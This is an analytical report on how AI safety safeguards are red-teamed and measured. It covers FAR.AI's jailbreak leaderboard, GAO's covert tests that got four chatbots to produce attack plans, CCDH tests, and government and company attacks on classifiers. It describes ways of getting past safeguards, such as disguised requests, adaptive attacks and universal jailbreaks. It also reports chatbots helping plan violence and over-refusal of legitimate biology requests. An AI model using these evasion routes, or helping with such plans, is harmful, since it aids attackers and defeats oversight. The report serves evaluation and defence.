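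All the prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without it would have to build one or find another way to break the models, so Timm and colleagues present the figures as a relative measure.

### Why zero successes gives only a lower bound

If a share p of the variants in the pool are universal, the chance of finding none in n random draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 draws, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So the failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence that fewer than about one variant in 334 is universal, but the share could still be one in 400, one in a million, or zero. The lower bound on cost is the price of the search if the share is as high as the data allow. The real cost could be far greater, or infinite if the pool contains no universal jailbreak.

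The published bound of $14,200 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the estimate. It works out to more than $42 for each of the 334 variants, whereas FAR.AI spent about $4 per variant on Grok and $5 on Gemini. The bound is also $14,200 for Grok in biology, although the formula depends on each model's prices. It is the same whether or not the attacker screens variants, although screening should make it several times lower.

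If a variant cost as much to test on Claude as on Grok or Gemini, the lower bound would be roughly $1,200 to $1,700. That is 20 to 30 times Grok's $58 and four to six times Gemini's $278. FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varied "over a hundredfold" is based on comparing a simple average for Grok with a bound from the attacker model, and it may not hold if both figures are calculated the same way. The true gap could still exceed a hundredfold, since nobody knows how far the costs for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol are above the bound.

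The bound also applies only to people who search the way FAR.AI did. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which they say are more expensive but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute eventually broke every system. Within six months, the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. Even at $500 an hour, seven hours of a specialist's time would cost $3,500, a quarter of FAR.AI's bound. Those were 2025 systems, but a jailbreak of Fable 5 became known in June 2026, a month before FAR.AI tested the model.

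### A judge that misses jailbreaks more often than it invents them

Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade the several hundred thousand answers, which were too many for people to read. The model scored how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed on all three.

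To check the judge's grades, five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge agreed with them on 89.0% of the answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Red-teamers who labelled the same answer were fairly consistent with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

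The 89.0% agreement rate slightly overstates the judge's accuracy. Agreement was 86.0% at first, and the team then labelled again the 84 answers where the judge and the person had disagreed. The reviewers didn't know what the judge had decided, and they changed 18 labels. But rechecking just the disagreements can only raise the agreement rate, because it misses the answers that the judge and the person both got wrong.

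For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, the team deliberately chose about equal numbers of answers that the judge had counted as jailbreaks and answers it had rejected. Of the 194 counted as jailbreaks, 188 really were, but so were 58 of the 206 rejected. FAR.AI's reported successes are therefore very probably real, while its reported failures are much less certain.

This matters most in biology, where the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If that rate held for every variant, a variant that worked on all 72 biological requests would score only about 67% and would usually fall short of the 75% threshold. The judge can't have been that unreliable with every variant, since it found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of any for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it looks, because the judge may have missed some jailbreaks that worked.

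The ranking of the four models is much more reliable. The judge missed real jailbreaks about equally often for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), so its errors are unlikely to explain why Grok 4.5 had more than three times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini. The team also checked 100 random answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the models from the two strongest companies, and found no real jailbreaks after a second look.

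Those samples contained no real jailbreaks, so nobody can calculate how often the judge misses them for Claude or GPT models. None of the labelled answers came from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the judge would have had to miss hundreds of variants that each worked on most requests to make a model as weak as Gemini look unbreakable, and the errors FAR.AI measured are far too small for that.

### Which safeguards the test reached

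Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's API rejected a plain request before the model generated anything. The table averages their results for the two kinds of request:

| Plain requests blocked | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
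| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Gemini's API rejected nearly all the biological requests and almost nothing else, and biology is the one domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for Gemini. Grok's results are similar, which suggests that biological filters provided much of the protection at both companies. However, Grok's API also blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests, and the thrifty attacker could still break Grok more cheaply in chemistry than in any other domain, so a filter that blocks many plain requests may miss most disguised ones.

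GPT-5.6 Sol's results are harder to explain, because its API let through most plain requests about chemicals, explosives and nuclear material, yet none of the 1,500 variants became universal in those domains. The model's training may have stopped the variants, or a monitor may have acted after the model began to answer. Claude's API blocked every plain request, so the results without jailbreaks are no evidence of what the model would have done by itself.

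The blocking rates cover only plain requests. Timm and colleagues do not break down the jailbreak attempts the same way, so an outsider can't tell which layer stopped them.

The results may not apply to the chat apps or to cloud hosts. FAR.AI also did not test the models as agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps.

Another gap is that FAR.AI's dollar estimates include the price of requests but not accounts lost to suspension or the risk of getting caught. This makes the attacker's job look easier than it would be for an ordinary customer. In stage 1, FAR.AI sent 40 harmful requests for each variant. At the rates it found, an attacker would send about 640 requests about weapons or hacking for each universal jailbreak on Grok, and about 2,200 for each one on Gemini. A company that reviewed its traffic would have a good chance of noticing them.

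Like AILuminate, the leaderboard doesn't count the harmless requests that a system blocks. This omission is a concern with Claude because *RefusalBench* found that Anthropic's API also blocked many legitimate biology requests.

### The Minimal Standard and the companies' replies

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under this standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the toolkit's jailbreaks can reliably obtain usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the standard. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can pass and still be insecure.

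The standard is most useful for identifying poor safeguards. One working universal jailbreak shows that a model fails, and companies can't easily excuse the failure as unavoidable when their competitors withstood the same attacks. Passing is weaker evidence of good safeguards, and will become weaker still if developers train against the toolkit's published categories without improving their defences against new attacks.

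Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He has a point, since FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct or would help anyone build a weapon. FAR.AI argues that they probably would, partly because *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that jailbreaks only slightly reduce the strongest models' abilities. But the objection doesn't make Gemini's result less serious, since the universal jailbreaks covered chemical and nuclear weapons, which Google itself presumably counts as severe. Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, credited Claude's result to the company's sustained investment in safeguards.

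Some of the publicity overstated FAR.AI's results. Antipov (2026) is headlined *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for $58"). The $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one of five domains, and nobody tested whether the answers would produce a bomb. FAR.AI invited this kind of reading by claiming in its launch post that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested", although its technical results include no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

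Like Gray Swan, FAR.AI also works for some of the companies it might rank. On its *model evaluation* page, FAR.AI says its testing helped several frontier developers improve their safeguards before and after release. It does not name the developers there, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI had already trained against similar attacks.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still described only these four models in November 2026. By then Gray Swan had results for newer models. Grok's biological safeguards improved between versions 4.3 and 4.5 while its other safeguards did not, so the July results are a poor guide to how the newer models would do.

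## The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests of four chatbots

FAR.AI's cost estimates leave out the accounts an attacker would lose to suspension. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran tests in which companies could suspend the investigators' accounts, and did. In spring 2026, the investigators tried to get plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They posed as ordinary users, and the companies did not know about the tests (Meyer, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, 2026).

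GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports the results. All four platforms refused requests, removed text or suspended the account at some point. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, and each platform gave them what GAO judged a viable attack plan in under 12 hours.

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to look into malicious uses of commercial AI. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tested each platform only once.

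### How GAO checked the plans

GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", as Lichtenberg reports in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (2026). Its staff first worked out with experts which parts of a plan they could check safely, then did research, visited the proposed sites and interviewed specialists, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

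The site visits also found mistakes in the plans. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong places and that high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see. GAO did not test every step, so nobody knows whether any of the plans would have worked from start to finish. GAO still checked much more than most red-teaming benchmarks, whose judges seldom test whether an answer is true.

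It is harder to say how much the chatbots would help a real attacker. According to the web summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the platforms turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO's four tests did not include a second team doing the same job without AI, which GAO would have needed to measure the time saved. GAO also warned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Hassan left out this caveat when she said a terrorist could log on and have a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours.

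### A harmful plan from mostly harmless answers

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) includes Walsh's account of a discussion between GAO and one company about more than 300 prompts that the investigators had submitted. The company's representatives said that a third of the prompts got benign answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something less harmful.

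The three thirds account for almost all the answers, leaving almost no room for harmful ones, yet GAO got a plan from every platform. Either the fractions are rough and a few harmful answers were lost in rounding, or the investigators built part of the plan from answers that the company considered benign. If 5% of 300 answers were harmful, for example, the investigators would have had 15 harmful answers, possibly enough for a plan. A benchmark that graded each answer separately would record an attack success rate of 5% or less for a conversation in which, in GAO's view, the safeguards failed completely.

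Walsh said the company was "almost showing off their safeguards". The breakdown shows that the safeguards were active, but the number of refusals is poor evidence of protection when the person can keep asking.

### What GAO kept secret

GAO withheld its prompts and the technical content of the plans to prevent misuse of its work. For the same reason, it referred to the platforms only as A, B, C and D, so readers cannot tell which one produced which plan. If GAO had named them, an attacker could have learned where to go for help with a particular kind of attack.

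The missing names matter less than the missing details of the weaknesses. Each platform had only one run, and the scenarios differed between platforms, so names would mostly have encouraged a ranking that the evidence could not support. Without the details, outsiders cannot check a company's later claim to have fixed a particular weakness.

### The companies' comments

GAO published its report with comments from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok). All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models, and OpenAI told ABC News that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT".

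This is a fair objection to using the results as evidence about the products on sale in November. It does not affect the finding about the spring, when customers were using the tested versions. OpenAI also could not repeat its main objection to CCDH's GPT-5 test, because GAO's investigators had used ChatGPT itself rather than the API.

Anthropic made the most detailed criticisms of the method. It did not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from an AI system by misrepresenting a request's purpose, but it said it could not verify GAO's findings. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, and at least one company had enough information to sort its chatbot's answers into categories. Outsiders can verify less of the findings than Anthropic can, whatever GAO shared with it.

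Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models. Whatever its reasons, comparing a platform that faced the bombing scenario with one that faced the grid scenario is unreliable, because a difference between their results could come from the task, the product or luck. Random assignment makes the choice of task fair, but four platforms are too few to separate these causes.

Anthropic said it assumes that "any single protection can be defeated" and therefore combines several layers of safeguards. The other companies also described multiple layers. GAO's results are a serious problem for this defence, because the investigators got past every layer that operates before or during a conversation. They may not have tested the slower layers, such as staff review. A review the next day can't retract a plan the chatbot has already given, but it could still identify the user before an attack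 takes place.

### Account suspension as a safeguard

Refusing a request stops one attempt, while suspending the account can end the whole series. Suppose a company suspends an account with probability q after each refusal. The chance that the account survives n refusals is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The company that discussed its 300 prompts counted about 100 refusals. If each refusal carried a 1% chance of suspension, an account would have a 37% chance of remaining active after 100 refusals. If each carried a 5% chance, the account would have less than a 1% chance of remaining active. Even a fairly lenient policy should therefore stop most people who keep asking, unless they open another account.

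GAO lists suspended accounts among the safeguards it triggered, but it still got a plan from every platform. Its results table combines refusals, removed text and suspensions in one row, so it does not show how many platforms suspended an account or how soon. The missing detail is unfortunate because covert product tests are one of the few ways outsiders can get evidence on suspensions.

A company could suspend people sooner, but it would also suspend more innocent ones. A service might have 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If its monitor flags 90% of the planners and only 0.01% of everyone else, it will flag 90 planners and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged accounts would belong to a planner. The company might reasonably suspend all the flagged accounts and let people appeal, but it could not reasonably report them all to the police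 without investigating each case.

What a company does after suspending an account can matter more than the suspension. beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, a repost of a CCDH announcement, describes the school shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's staff had flagged the person's use of ChatGPT as possibly linked to violence. The company banned the account but did not alert the police, and the shooting took place months later. A test that counted the ban as a success would have scored this case as a working safeguard.

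### Ten chat apps and users who gave themselves away

CCDH and CNN tested chat apps on violent attacks a few months before GAO did, with a very different kind of simulated user. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys between November and December 2025, in 18 scenarios that included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The ten apps were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

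The researchers tested whether the apps would detect what the user was planning. They put clues in the conversation, such as racist language or anger at a political opponent, and then asked about weapons and places to target. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, eight of the ten apps helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only My AI and Claude refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses. *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that quotes CCDH's findings, says that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

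| | GAO | CCDH and CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Spring 2026 | November to December 2025 |
| Products | 4 | 10 |
| Scenarios per product | 1 | 18 |
| Tester's approach | Kept going until the safeguards gave way | Gave clues to a violent purpose, then asked for help |
| What the testers judged | A finished plan | Each response |
| Result | All 4 gave a viable plan | 8 helped in more than half of responses |

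The CCDH and CNN test used 18 scenarios per app, which is enough for a rough ranking. If answers within a scenario tend to be alike, as repeated answers to the same prompt were in *Fake Friend*, the margin of error on Claude's 76% is about 20 points. The three-point difference between Perplexity and Meta AI could therefore be chance, but the gap between Perplexity and Claude is far too large for that.

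Claude did best in the CCDH and CNN test but still gave GAO's investigators a plan. These results are compatible, because a model that recognises the intent of an obviously angry teenager asking about weapons may not recognise that of an adult who hides it and has hours to spend. The CCDH and CNN results also suggest that Walsh overstated the problem when he said that working out the motive behind a question "is currently beyond this technology", because Claude responded to the motive fairly often when the user left clues to it.

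Conversely, an app could help careless teenagers most of the time and still have account monitoring that would stop a persistent adult, so neither test can replace the other.

### What four successful runs are worth

GAO succeeded in all four runs. If every platform had the same chance p of providing a plan in such a run, the chance of four successes would be p⁴, which is below 5% when p is less than about 47%. The results are therefore good evidence that a capable team would succeed about half the time or more across these products. For any one platform, though, a single success is compatible with any success rate above 5%. Walsh said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample".

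Ranking the platforms reliably would take far more work. Suppose one platform produces a plan in 90% of runs and another in 60%. GAO would need about 32 runs on each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 hours a run, testing all four platforms this way on just one scenario would take about 1,500 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work for one person. The companies would probably change their products before the testing was finished.

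No one else could repeat the four runs either, because the prompts are secret and the investigators presumably changed their approach as they learned what each chatbot would accept. FAR.AI's fixed scripts, by contrast, can run unchanged on each new model. Few outside researchers could attempt a test like GAO's, since a private person who asks a chatbot for help with a bombing could lose their account and attract police attention.

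But a single counterexample can refute some claims about safeguards. If a company said that its filters, training and account monitoring together prevented customers from getting help with a terrorist attack, one successful run on the real product would refute the claim, whereas a thousand successful API requests might not. Secrecy strengthens that evidence, because a company that doesn't know about a test can't give the tester's account special treatment. GAO's four runs show that in spring 2026 none of the four companies could rely on its safeguards to stop a determined customer. They do not show which company has the best safeguards, and GAO made no recommendations.

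## What companies and admitted testers see in private

GAO's investigators saw what any customer sees, so they could tell that the safeguards had failed but not which layer was at fault. The companies can examine each layer separately, and they let some outside testers do the same.

An admitted tester may get an unreleased model, or a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training and answers almost anything. The company may switch off one filter at a time, show the tester how a filter scored each message, or suspend account bans so testing can continue. Company staff can also study records of what customers ask.

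OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that came out with the model in July, shows what this access makes possible. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with different safeguards in place:

| Setup | Tasks solved |
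|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly weakened the model, and the original safeguards cut what it could achieve by about 88%. The final 0% is less impressive because OpenAI had just adjusted its defences to stop this attack.

Companies can also use private usage logs to estimate how often harmful answers occur in ordinary use. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last reply for past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, and estimated from the results that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The estimate is for the model before any filter acts, and covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A benchmark of harmful requests can't produce such a figure because it doesn't measure how often people make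 those requests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ask whether public conversations could substitute for these private logs.

### How much access testers get

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator on external testing records the deepest access each of eight companies had given any outside tester. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

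| Company | Deepest access recorded | Longest continuous access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early snapshots through the API | Not stated | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | 2 to 3 weeks | Testers, freely for tests of the released model, with approval for earlier tests |
| Google DeepMind | Model through the API, filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Company staff write the reports |
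| xAI | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than 5 weeks | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated | Testers, freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

By this measure, xAI gave testers the most access, but it did not name them, so outsiders can't ask what they found. A later Grok model was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's tests. Deep access lets testers look for weaknesses, but it doesn't ensure that the company fixes them.

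The indicator's ranking of access also suits some tests better than others. A helpful-only model with no filters is ideal for testing what a model knows, but it can't be used to test the safeguards because they have been removed. To test safeguards, testers must have them running and be able to see how they reach their decisions, which the indicator does not record.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

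In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results on 27 August.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* describes the findings that drew the most attention. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan attacks on sporting events, make explosives and shop for nuclear material on the dark web, usually after a direct request. The article also reproduces a March 2026 social media post with the claim that "The AI you use every day" had helped to plan terrorist attacks.

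The post was wrong about what Anthropic had tested. Both companies had relaxed some safeguards outside their models so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests. Anthropic's misuse tests also used a system prompt that encouraged the model to comply, while ChatGPT's instructions presumably don't. A developer could write such a prompt for the API, so the finding is somewhat relevant to real use. But that developer would also have faced whatever safeguards OpenAI had relaxed for Anthropic.

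VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the test scenarios simulated difficult or high-stakes situations "rather than ordinary use cases". By the time the results came out, both companies had launched newer models than the ones tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

OpenAI's tests of Claude have similar limits. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a jailbreak test with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The main score was the average result on the worst 10% of attempts. Claude did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that mistakes by the automated grader caused most of the gap.

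A score based on the worst tenth of attempts is especially sensitive to such grading mistakes. Each model faced about 1,200 attempts, so the worst tenth is about 120. A grader that wrongly marked 5% of safe answers as harmful would create up to 60 false failures, enough to fill half of that tenth. OpenAI found that these errors were more common for Claude, often because Claude redirected a request to something harmless where another model would have refused bluntly.

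Another OpenAI test measured whether models obey their system prompt when a user pushes against it. OpenAI replayed conversations that its red-teamers had developed against its own models. Claude did very well, but nobody had looked for the arguments that would work best on Claude. OpenAI warned that the comparisons were not like for like and that readers should not draw sweeping conclusions.

The exercise measured how the models behaved with less protection around them. This is useful because a filter will sometimes miss an attack, leaving the model's training as the main remaining protection. But the results are poor evidence of how often either company's customers could get harmful help.

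### Government testers and unfinished safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have had much closer access to the safeguards. Both are government bodies that work with the companies by voluntary agreement. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work.

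OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

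The UK institute worked on safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the internal rules on biological content and the written reasoning of the monitor that judges conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections on request, as well as its account-banning system. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

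The team filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers, corrected how it enforced its policies and changed the product's configuration. The configuration problems had let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Even a filter that scores perfectly on a benchmark gives no protection against traffic that doesn't pass through it. Someone testing the filter or the model separately would not have found these problems, and OpenAI singled out the tests of the whole product as especially useful.

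US CAISI and UK AISI both tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained to recognise jailbreaks and dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had models at every level of protection, from none to full. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against stronger defences while watching the classifier's scores.

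The testers found several ways to mislead Anthropic's classifiers or disguise harmful text, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, because patching that single attack would have left similar attacks possible. When Anthropic published its account, it was still working to fix another universal jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system.

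Real attackers don't have these advantages, so the results could make the safeguards look weaker than they are in practice. OpenAI argues that by the end of the project, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned them before they finished. This is plausible, but the test couldn't confirm it because OpenAI had switched off the bans. GAO's success the following spring doesn't refute that prediction, because developing a reusable jailbreak would take many more attempts than GAO's investigators made.

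### 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

A few months later, Anthropic published detailed results from its own red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of the classifiers. Anthropic asked red-teamers to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and paid bounties for success.

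An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. To count as working, an answer had to meet at least half as many of the grader's criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. These are the results for three of the versions:

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
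|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |

The previous generation of classifiers evaluated the answer without the question. An exchange classifier evaluates them together, which makes it harder to hide the meaning of an answer. The two-stage version screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more.

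The vulnerability rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the previous generation and the first exchange classifier were equally vulnerable, the newer one would still do at least this much better by luck about a quarter of the time. The time needed to find a complete jailbreak also suggests an improvement. The four found against the previous generation took an average of 27 hours, and the one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

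The final system adds a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes and takes very little compute. After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody had found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Only Anthropic could have measured how often the system would interrupt real users. It ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. An earlier version had refused 0.38%.

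How reassuring the 1,700 hours of testing are depends on who did the testing. Nobody found a complete jailbreak of the two-stage system in its bounty programme either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who had seen only the bounty results would have thought that system much harder to break than it was, and the results for the final system could be misleading in the same way.

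A successful jailbreak may also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Two attacks on the previous generation cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce the model's capability less.

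### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for other requests

Anthropic's tests covered only weapons of mass destruction, and protection in other areas can be much weaker. Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, said in late 2025 that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful requests. Times also differed between companies, from about 30 minutes for some recent models to about five hours for others.

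The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers two explanations for the gap between subjects. Companies build some of their monitors to recognise a single kind of misuse, so those monitors don't cover other requests. Some subjects also have fewer legitimate uses, so a company can block more requests without annoying its customers. Coverage can be incomplete even within one subject, and the institute found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

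A company may truthfully report that experts needed hours to get a model's help with a biological weapon, while someone on social media may get the same model to write something vile in a few minutes. Davies gave this as a reason why company documents and online posts seem to contradict each other. Neither figure fairly summarizes the product, and averaging them would be worse, because the difficulty of getting past the biology filter doesn't affect someone who wants help with fraud.

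In a more recent test, on cyberattacks, the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), probably describing the same test, also reports that it took about six hours to get hacking help from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

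OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as developing software exploits, and they appeared not to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI reproduced and dealt with the specific attacks before launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

The increase from ten minutes to six hours shouldn't be read as progress on a single scale, because Davies did not name the model or say which other requests his team had tried. The newer accounts also don't give times for biology and cyber on the same model. OpenAI's tests of its own monitoring suggest that a gap between the two remains. On difficult examples, the system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of cyber ones, so it missed nearly four times as large a share of the cyber cases. However, the two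 sets of examples may not be equally hard.

None of the fixed scripts on FAR.AI's leaderboard was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK institute could break the same model's cyber safeguards within hours because its experts adapted their attacks, read the monitor's reasoning and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The institute had also done its reported testing before launch, and OpenAI had fixed those particular jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI ran its scripts.

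### Capability tests with the safeguards off

Many of the most alarming private results come from capability tests, which measure what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards work. Testers usually remove the safeguards so that refusals don't hide the model's abilities. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

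The result is a serious warning about what someone could do after getting past OpenAI's safeguards, or if a similar model leaked, but it doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to get past. The institute had made the same distinction with GPT-5.5, testing its capabilities and safeguards separately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's warning that the capability results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can obtain.

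A third kind of test in company documents falls between these two and is easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives jailbreak scores for the model with its refusal training but without the product's filters.

| Test | Safeguards present | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Few or none | What a person could do after getting past the safeguards |
| Model-only jailbreak test | Refusal training | How well the model refuses by itself |
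| Full-system test | Training and filters, sometimes account bans | How hard it is to get harmful help from the product |

In one test of the models alone, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol to 94.3%. In a capability test by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. So Astra, the newer model, refuses more reliably but is also more dangerous when it fails to refuse. These results don't establish whether a customer is now more or less likely to get serious help with an attack, because that also depends on the filters and on how hard people try.

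### How far to trust private results

The best reason to believe the private results is that many of them are unflattering. OpenAI published that the UK institute had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round, and that it expected to find more jailbreaks. Anthropic included a footnote about experts who broke its two-stage system. Neither company had to disclose this, and one that wanted only good publicity probably wouldn't have. The government testers also have no competing product to sell. Their access lets them find problems that a public benchmark would almost certainly miss, such as traffic that bypasses the filters.

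But readers usually learn about these tests from the company that was tested. When OpenAI and Anthropic described the government work in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and NIST both published short statements and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. Testers who see an OpenAI model before release sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI agrees with them on the excerpts in its system cards but makes the final decision.

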